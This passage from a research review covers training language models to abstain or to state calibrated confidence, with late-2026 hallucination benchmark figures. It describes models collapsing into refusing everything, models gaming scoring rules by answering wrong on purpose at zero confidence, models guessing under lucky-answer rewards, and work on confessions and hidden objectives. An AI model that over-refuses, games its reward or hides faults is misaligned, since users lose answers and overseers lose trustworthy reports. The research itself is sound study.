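| 1 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 87.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 85.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 81.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 62.9 | 2.8 |

The methods performed similarly at low penalties, but at L = 10 Reinforced Hesitation gave 20 more right answers with about the same number of errors. Both methods would make the same decisions if the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated and the answers were equally good, so the gap comes from imperfect calibration, differences in answer quality, or both.

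The comparison favours Reinforced Hesitation in one respect, because it used five models, each trained for its own penalty, while the confidence method used only one. The confidence method's results are almost identical at L = 2 and L = 5, although the threshold rises from 67% to 83%, which suggests that the model rarely stated a confidence between those values. Using a separate set of problems to correct the model's stated confidence might have narrowed the gap between the methods, but the researchers used the numbers uncorrected.

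### Collapse into constant abstention

Training can leave a model abstaining on everything, which is sometimes the best it can do. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained the medical model with L = 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions. This was reasonable because none of their medical models was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered, and the threshold was 91%.

On the logic puzzles, however, the collapse at L = 20 happened because training failed to find a better policy than constant abstention. The version trained with L = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20, whereas constant abstention scores zero.

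In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure the "abstention trap". They trace it to early training, when most of the response groups that affect how often the model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If seven responses are wrong and one abstains, then with L = 1 the abstention gets an advantage of +0.875. Many such groups push the model to abstain in general, including on questions it could learn to answer. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all rewards are equal and learning stops. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with 64 questions per step, the fewest they tried, it soon abstained on everything.

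The trap doesn't require a complete lack of right answers, as Arora and colleagues showed mathematically. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns c and a wrong answer earns 0, which corresponds to a threshold of c. Ordinary training maximises

p_right + c × p_abstain

where p is the probability of each outcome. The gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the model, shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty. They instead maximise

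(1 − c) × log p_right + c × log(1 − p_wrong)

Here log p_right falls without limit as right answers become rarer, so the pressure to recover them remains. For example, suppose a simplified model with one score for each outcome abstains 99% of the time and is right 0.1% of the time, with c = 0.4. The push towards right answers is about 0.0006 with the ordinary objective and about 0.6 with the new one, or 1,000 times stronger. In practice, the method divides a fixed amount of credit among the right answers in a group, so a single right answer gets as much credit as eight would get in total, but the group must contain at least one.

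They first tested this on a small network that had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. With the ordinary objective, the network always retreated when the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, and almost stopped retreating when it was 0.1. Only a narrow range in between produced useful behaviour. The same collapse occurred when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with c = 0.4. With the new objective, that model ended training with 21% of the problems right, 58% declined and about 21% wrong.

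Model size also seems to matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two models on MedMCQA, giving +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for abstaining. This is the three-valued reward on a different scale, and the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + the reward for abstaining)/2. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

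| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, the smaller model, Granite, abstained on every question, while the larger one cut its errors from 27% to 10%. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the models is far too large to be chance. Before training, Granite got less than half of the questions right. If it could not tell which ones, its best policy would have been to abstain on all of them, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 65%.

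### Estimating what the model knows during training

Gao and colleagues propose a different way out of the trap. Their method, KARL, sets the reward according to whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, KARL treats the question as known and gives +1 for right answers and −1 for errors and abstentions. If none is, it gives +1 for abstaining and −1 for errors. This works like the tags in *R-Tuning*, except that KARL updates a question's label each time training uses the question.

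KARL also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the ordinary reward, which gives no advantage to abstaining when no answer in a group is right, so the model can improve before it learns caution. The second stage applies KARL's own reward to every question. Using only the ordinary reward in the first stage failed because the model stopped abstaining entirely, which left the second stage with no abstentions to reinforce.

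The KARL researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and compared KARL with other methods, including their own run of the *TruthRL* reward. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives results per 100 questions.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with a prompt allowing abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
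| *R-Tuning* | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| Ordinary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Reward from *TruthRL* (L = 1) | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL gave 4 more right answers and 38.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the prompted model. Compared with the *TruthRL* reward, it gave 7.8 more right answers but also 5.2 more wrong ones, which is better overall only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth less than 1.5 right answers. With Qwen2.5 7B, KARL got 26.3 right and 24.2 wrong, while the model trained with the *TruthRL* reward declined 83% of the questions and got 11.9 right and 5.1 wrong.

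### Guessing that survives

KARL's rule also explains why it leaves more errors. A single lucky answer makes a question count as known, and abstaining on that question then earns no more than a wrong answer. If a model is right once in eight attempts, the reward encourages it to keep guessing, even though a user would see seven errors for each right answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* shows the same effect in a simpler form. Neither model abstained when the penalty for abstaining was 0.5 points. The questions had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, which was exactly the threshold for answering.

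The objective that Arora and colleagues use to prevent collapse has a similar drawback. Suppose a model's answers to a question have a fixed chance q of being right, and q is below c. Under the ordinary objective, the model should never answer. Under the new one, it does best by answering in a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of attempts, which is 40% when c = 0.8 and q = 0.5.

The AIME result is consistent with this. The boldest version got 79.1% of the problems wrong, so it got at most 20.9% right. The cautious version therefore got at most 17.8% right, and it got 8.9% wrong. Even at that upper limit, only two-thirds of its answers were right, although c = 0.8 corresponds to a threshold of 80%. With the corresponding penalty of 4, it would have scored higher by declining every problem. The cautious version still made far fewer errors, but its caution doesn't match the threshold.

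A model can also keep guessing because it almost never tries abstaining. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended MATH problems, it abstained on 0.03% of them before training and on none afterwards, because there were almost no abstentions to reward. Its accuracy still improved to 66%, with the other 34% of answers wrong. Fine-tuning it first on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" got it to try abstaining, but made it much less accurate. After reinforcement learning, this version answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%.

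### Questions with checkable answers

All these methods need a way to decide whether an answer is right. This is easy for a maths problem with one numerical answer, but harder for factual questions, even short ones. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia and counted an answer as right only if it matched an accepted wording. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, with suggestions from ChatGPT, they found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so this doesn't give the overall error rate. Such mistakes penalise the model for correct answers.

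The experiment used four variants of the reward to train 12 copies of the model. The penalty for a wrong answer depended on the threshold in some variants and stayed fixed in others. At two thresholds not used in training, 65% and 85%, the variant with the highest average score gave about 22 right and 6 wrong answers per 100 trivia questions. The original model with the threshold in its prompt gave about 45 right and 34 wrong. The comparison between variants was inconclusive because the differences changed from one training run to the next. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the number of answers by only about 2 per 100 questions, even in a variant whose reward depended on the threshold.

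Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training an add-on to estimate whether each answer was correct. A program then withheld answers whose estimates fell below the threshold. This gave about 26 right and 4 wrong answers, and results were similar across its three training runs. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and the add-on used 2,000, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general. But it supports Moon's finding that a threshold works more reliably when it is applied outside the model.

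These methods don't cover longer answers, such as a biography or an explanation in several paragraphs, where some claims are right and others wrong. A single score for the whole response doesn't show which sentence the model should have left out or labelled. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes are too coarse for long answers.

### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

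An "I don't know" is more useful if it tells the user what information would help. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to do this using questions whose answers can't be determined. One example gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good response points out that y is undefined.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture with roughly 30% unanswerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the model received 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly identified the problem with the question. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. It also received points for following the required format.

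On answerable questions, this reward scores a wrong answer higher than an honest "I don't know", which is almost the reverse of the three-valued reward. It teaches a model to recognise a faulty question but gives it no reason to admit when it doesn't know an answer, so it is relevant to the Reality Filter's rule about asking for missing information but not to its rule against inventing facts.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the problem | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrongly declined |
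|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% | 8.5% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, but was much weaker on answerable ones. Its errors on answerable questions fell from about 32% to 22%. Including five examples in the prompt, without any training, achieved most of the gain on unanswerable questions. The reward for naming the problem added less than its size suggests. Without it, the model still named the problem in 50.2% of cases, because it had mostly learned to do so from the worked examples. Removing the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions raised wrong refusals from 20.4% to 36.2%.

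### Gains on unseen datasets

A model could learn to abstain only on questions that resemble its training data, so several studies tested their models on other datasets without further training. The table compares results per 100 questions before and after training to abstain. For Reinforced Hesitation, "Before" is a model trained with the ordinary reward. In the other rows, it is a prompted model.

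| Method and model | Trained on | Tested on | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Hesitation, L = 2, Qwen3-1.7B | Short medical questions | Long clinical cases (MedQA) | 52.5 → 18.9 | 47.5 → 7.1 |
| Reward from *TruthRL*, Llama 3.1 8B | Search queries | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 55.8 → 39.0 | 43.9 → 4.0 |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B | Search queries | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 55.8 → 57.7 | 43.9 → 9.5 |
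| Best variant in Terven and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Trivia | Search queries (NQ-Open) | 14.8 → 5.2 | 42.3 → 4.9 |

Errors fell sharply in every row of the table, so the habit of abstaining carries over, but choosing the right questions to decline carried over less reliably. KARL had the best result, keeping all of its right answers on the biomedical questions. The model trained by Terven and colleagues was wrong on about half of the search queries it answered, far too often for thresholds of 65% and 85%. On that dataset, both this model and the add-on scored lower than a program that declines everything.

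Models trained with reinforcement learning also handled a change of format better than the fine-tuned model. Gao and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice science questions, of which the original Llama answered 82% correctly. After *R-Tuning* on search queries, Llama declined 88% of the science questions. The model trained with KARL declined 9% and answered 80% correctly, while the one trained with the *TruthRL* reward declined 18% and answered 72% correctly.

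Training on answerable problems can also help models abstain from unanswerable questions. Arora and colleagues tested their maths model on *AbstentionBench*, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. The model scored 0.47 with one of the bolder instructions and 0.68 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary chat model of the same size. Liang and colleagues found smaller gains on two benchmarks new to their model. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40% on one and from 82% to 91% on the other.

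## Training models to state how sure they are

A model that declines a question because it is only 60% sure withholds an answer that the user might have wanted with a warning. Researchers have therefore also trained models to answer and state their confidence, so that users can decide whether to rely on the answer. The ordinary reward does not train models to state their confidence accurately, because a right answer earns 1 point whether the model states 30% or 90% confidence.

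### Why an accurate number scores best

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. A widely used one is the squared error, or Brier score:

(q − z)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and always claims 90% pays 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, or 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 on average. If it claims 30%, it pays 0.49 when right and 0.09 when wrong, which averages 0.21. No other number does better, because for a model with a chance p of being right, the average penalty is

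p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term depends only on the model's knowledge. The second penalizes the model for misstating its confidence and is zero only when q equals p.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and z, the same model's average penalty would be 0.42 for claiming 30% and 0.30 for claiming 0%, so training would push it towards the false claim of 0%.

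When a proper scoring rule is the whole reward, a model can still avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by subtracting the squared error from the ordinary reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), and it is the confidence training that Mohamadi and colleagues compared with Reinforced Hesitation. The reward is

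R = z − (q − z)²

The table shows what it pays at four levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that states its confidence accurately gets an average reward of p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

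The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty, and then gave its confidence as a number.

To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. An error of 0.37 means stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The table also shows AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The "other tasks" are six datasets, including SimpleQA and school maths, that were not used in training.

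| | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with a loss of about one point in accuracy. After ordinary training, the model's confidence did not indicate which answers were right. On the other tasks, ordinary training worsened calibration, while RLCR halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large. The HotpotQA result may be unusually good because the model could detect when a paragraph was missing, whereas a question about a stranger's birthday contains no such clue.

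In a second experiment, on maths problems, calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR. Accuracy was about 73% with both. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on tasks outside maths from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A prompt could not replace this training. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

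The trained model's confidence levels were still inconsistent. When it answered the same question several times and gave incompatible answers, its confidence in those answers should have added up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks. A user who asked for someone's birthday twice could therefore get two different dates, each with 60% confidence.

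### Rewarding Doubt

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a harsher rule, the logarithmic score:

R = log q if the answer is right, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong

A wrong answer with 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues limited how close to 0% or 100% the number could get. This score is proper, but adding it to the correctness reward, as RLCR does with the squared error, would let a model score higher by answering wrong on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 points by answering honestly, and zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. They avoided this by having the model write its answer first and then training only the confidence number, from 0 to 10, that followed.

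The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, then tested it, without further training, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA).

| Test | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

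The improvement on TriviaQA matters because its questions test recall, which is where chatbots fabricate. A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activity was equally well calibrated on TriviaQA (calibration error 0.02) but worse at ranking answers (0.82), and it was much worse calibrated on CommonsenseQA (0.48). The method also reduced calibration error in four other models, though all four had only 3 to 9 billion parameters.

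These gains probably come from information the model already had. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after calibration training and found that the main change was in the late layers, which turned an existing signal into a clearer number. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent some of their own ignorance without expressing it.

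### Confidence that hardly varies

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give users no help in choosing which answers to check. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%, its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. AUROC therefore matters as well, because it measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

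In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to maths problems from three open models and asked the models to state their confidence in each answer. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and even wrong answers got high ones. After the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its stated confidences were still concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

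The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. For each confidence value i, the push that training gives is

πᵢ × (average reward for value i − average reward overall)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand responses, the push towards that number is a thousandth of what it would otherwise be, however much better it would score. A model that almost never writes "I don't know" has the same problem in abstention training.

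To fix this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so each right response gets a target of 70% and each wrong one 20%. These targets still average 40%. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target, so that the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

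With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with no loss of accuracy. Four other training methods also improved. The problem may be less severe than the diagnosis suggests, because RLCR had already raised AUROC on the maths tests from 0.72 to 0.82 without the preparation. Its stated confidence therefore already tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

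### Judging prose by what readers can forecast

Most chatbot replies contain several claims, so a single confidence score can't show how sure the model is of each one. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a text linguistically calibrated if people who rely on it can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if a doctor reads a model's notes on many patients and concludes each time that a diagnosis is 60% likely, the diagnosis should be right about 60% of the time.

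This definition makes it possible to train on prose with a scoring rule for probabilities. Training has two stages:

1. The base model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merges them into one, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary expresses high confidence in the first and mentions the second as a possibility. The base model is then fine-tuned on such summaries.
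2. The model writes a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question, without seeing the question itself. A simulated reader uses only this paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer.

A paragraph that confidently supports a wrong answer gets a very low reward, while one that gives the right answer a 30% chance gets a higher one. The paragraph also has to be informative, because a reader who learns nothing from it can't give the right answer a high probability.

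Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with a version trained only to include the right answer. Readers of the new model's paragraphs made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers, and tests with simulated readers showed the same result on science and biomedical questions. The model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less knowledge.

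The method also worked on biographies, although the training did not include any. An example about the racing car designer Rory Byrne shows its limits. The model wrote that it was uncertain whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, which gives readers a reason to check, but he was born in South Africa. It also gave 90% confidence that he had won a "prestigious Loeb Award" for design.

Accuracy in the biographies also rose, which Band and colleagues attribute partly to less precise claims. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than a statement naming his team and the year he joined it, so a model can raise its accuracy by giving less detail.

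### Confidence for each claim

Newer methods train models to rate their confidence in each part of a long answer. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a fact-checking model with access to evidence also scores each sentence, and the reward is higher the closer the model's score is to the fact-checker's. With this training, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were better calibrated than with methods that compare many sampled answers, and they produced their scores about 20 times faster.

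But a sentence can contain several claims. If a biography gives the right birth year and the wrong university in one sentence, a score of 5 may be accurate, but the reader can't tell from it which claim to doubt.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, a method in which the model reasons about the topic and then lists separate claims, each with its own confidence score. An uncertain date might get 0.3. A program removes claims that score below a chosen threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, showing their scores.

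They first tried a single reward for both true claims and accurate confidence, as in RLCR. About 95% of the resulting confidence scores were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. Squared error penalizes this overconfidence only slightly. When 84% of claims are true, roughly the rate in this experiment, always stating 84% confidence has an average penalty of 0.134, and always stating 95% has one of 0.147. The number of true claims in an answer changes its reward much more, which can easily obscure this difference.

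*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a more general reason for the difficulty. It proves that when a model is overconfident but still tends to be more confident when it is correct, the change that would most improve its accuracy works against the change that would improve its calibration.

Liu and Wang therefore trained the two separately. For calibration, they gave the model pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence scores, and trained it to prefer the one whose scores fit the facts. Then, for accuracy, they used a reward of z − 0.6 for each claim, leaving the confidence scores out of the training. A true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This is the three-valued reward from abstention training, with a penalty of 1.5, applied to claims instead of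 whole answers.

| Test | Claims that were true, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% → 84.4% | 0.54 → 0.67 |
| LongFact | 74.5% → 90.2% | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Biographies | 45.7% → 65.9% | 0.69 → 0.68 |

Llama 3.1 8B made far fewer false claims, but its confidence still poorly indicated which of its claims were false. On biographies, its calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

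Other models have the same difficulty with single facts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested models on long answers that a program could check exactly. The models' confidence separated good lines from bad ones fairly well, but for individual facts many models did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Models' confidence is therefore least reliable at the level of detail needed to put "[Unverified]" next to a single doubtful date in a paragraph.

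### Calibrated falsehoods

This kind of training doesn't correct a model's false answers. In the *Rewarding Doubt* experiment, Llama got 37% of the trivia questions wrong both before and after training. *LoVeC* deliberately doesn't penalize false sentences that the model gives low confidence scores. Such a model is better for users only if they notice the numbers and act on them.

The number may also not match the answer's wording. RLCR rewards only the answer's correctness and the number that follows, so a reply that calls a date "certain" and then gives it 30% confidence earns the same reward as one that calls it a guess and gives the same number. A user who copies the first reply without the number passes on a confident fabrication. The *MetaFaith* score that Liu and colleagues used for hedges would detect this mismatch, but the RLCR reward doesn't include it. Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning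 method avoids the problem because the hedge is part of the answer.

Models' stated confidence helped Kumaran and colleagues predict when the models would abstain, but its correlation with the models' output probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A developer who wants stated confidence to determine what users see can have a program delete low-confidence claims, as Liu and Wang did.

Confident errors remain hard to catch with any of these methods. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied whether asking models about their beliefs could expose deceptive answers, and warns that this check can miss falsehoods that a model confidently endorses. It also notes that a reported belief doesn't establish what the model believes internally.

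### Confessions

In OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions", the model answers and then writes a separate report on where its answer fell short. Training rewards this report only for its honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the method and some follow-up results.

The separation matters because admitting a fault in the answer can lower the answer's score. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to an essay with an invented reference because the reference looks convincing. The model would lose that point if it admitted the invention in the essay, but if it does so in a separate confession, it keeps the point and can earn a second for the admission. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in. They hypothesize that such training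 will make confessions as honest as possible.

Under this arrangement, confessing also doesn't by itself discourage the model from inventing references. The model still earns the point for its essay, and the user still receives the false reference unless somebody reads the confession and acts on it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the trained models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved. This is encouraging for cases when a model knows it has broken a rule, such as by taking a shortcut it was told to avoid. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because a model can report only the faults it recognises. If it wrongly believes that a well-known researcher wrote a certain paper, an honest confession will not mention the error.

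A related method has the same limit. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 385 high-school questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives that researchers had given them in unrelated tasks. But a model can probably recognise a wrong answer to a high-school question, so the training teaches it to admit errors it can already recognise without teaching it to find others.

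According to *Split Personality Training*, both methods could also, in theory, make the model less capable, because they change the same parameters it uses for its normal work. The paper instead trains the honest reporter as an add-on that is switched off while the main model writes, so the add-on cannot affect the answer.

Simply asking for a separate report may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) had models fill in a structured record alongside their answer, in a scenario where they could hide that a tool had not yet returned its result. The models had no training for this, and they wrote the record and the answer together. The record mirrored the prose, so a reader checking the answer against it would have found the same account in both.

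## How trained honesty holds up in deployed models

The training experiments described so far mostly used small open models and changed one behaviour at a time. Commercial chatbots are much larger and go through many kinds of training, so testing the finished product is the main way outsiders learn how well it admits ignorance. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe one such test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

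The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and programming. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative documents, and the researchers tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Models have to answer from memory, without a search tool.

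However, the prompt does instruct the models to give only the answer and to be clear if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results therefore show how models behave when they have permission to abstain, and they may abstain less often without it.

Another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, so a clearly labelled guess is not penalised. But a model that follows the request to give only the answer cannot label it as a guess.

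The test's "hallucination rate" is

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, which is 23.6% of all questions. The other 16.4% are abstentions and any partly right answers.

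The rate can also rise even when a model makes no new errors. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it learned the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, and its rate would rise to 67%. Comparing rates makes little sense without also comparing accuracy.

Jackson and colleagues' main score avoids this problem by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, as the scoring rule does with a penalty of 1. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

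### Figures from late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates on the new version of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before answering). Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), both at maximum effort.

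The next table gives approximate counts per 100 questions for three models, calculated from their published scores. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is also calculated.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 |

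Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon gave 9 fewer right answers than Fable but also 17 fewer wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is less impressive than it looks. Argon was not among the top three on the main score, so it scored 46 at most. With so few wrong answers, a score that low means it got fewer than half of the questions right. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question.

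Still, the best models have improved a lot in a year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered about 40 of every 100 questions wrongly, compared with 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The new questions can't explain the improvement, since most models score lower on them. Part of it came early, with the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports.

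OpenAI's models have changed quickly as well. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so the newer model was more cautious without giving fewer right answers overall. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, but the questions had changed by then, so the figure doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-6 Astra.

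None of these comparisons can show which training method lowered the rate. Successive models differ in size, data and much else, and a company could have rewarded abstention, trained the model to judge its confidence better, or used a method it hasn't described. Size alone doesn't reliably lower the rate. Among the open models that Jackson and colleagues tested, larger ones knew more but did not consistently hallucinate less.

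### A developer's own figure

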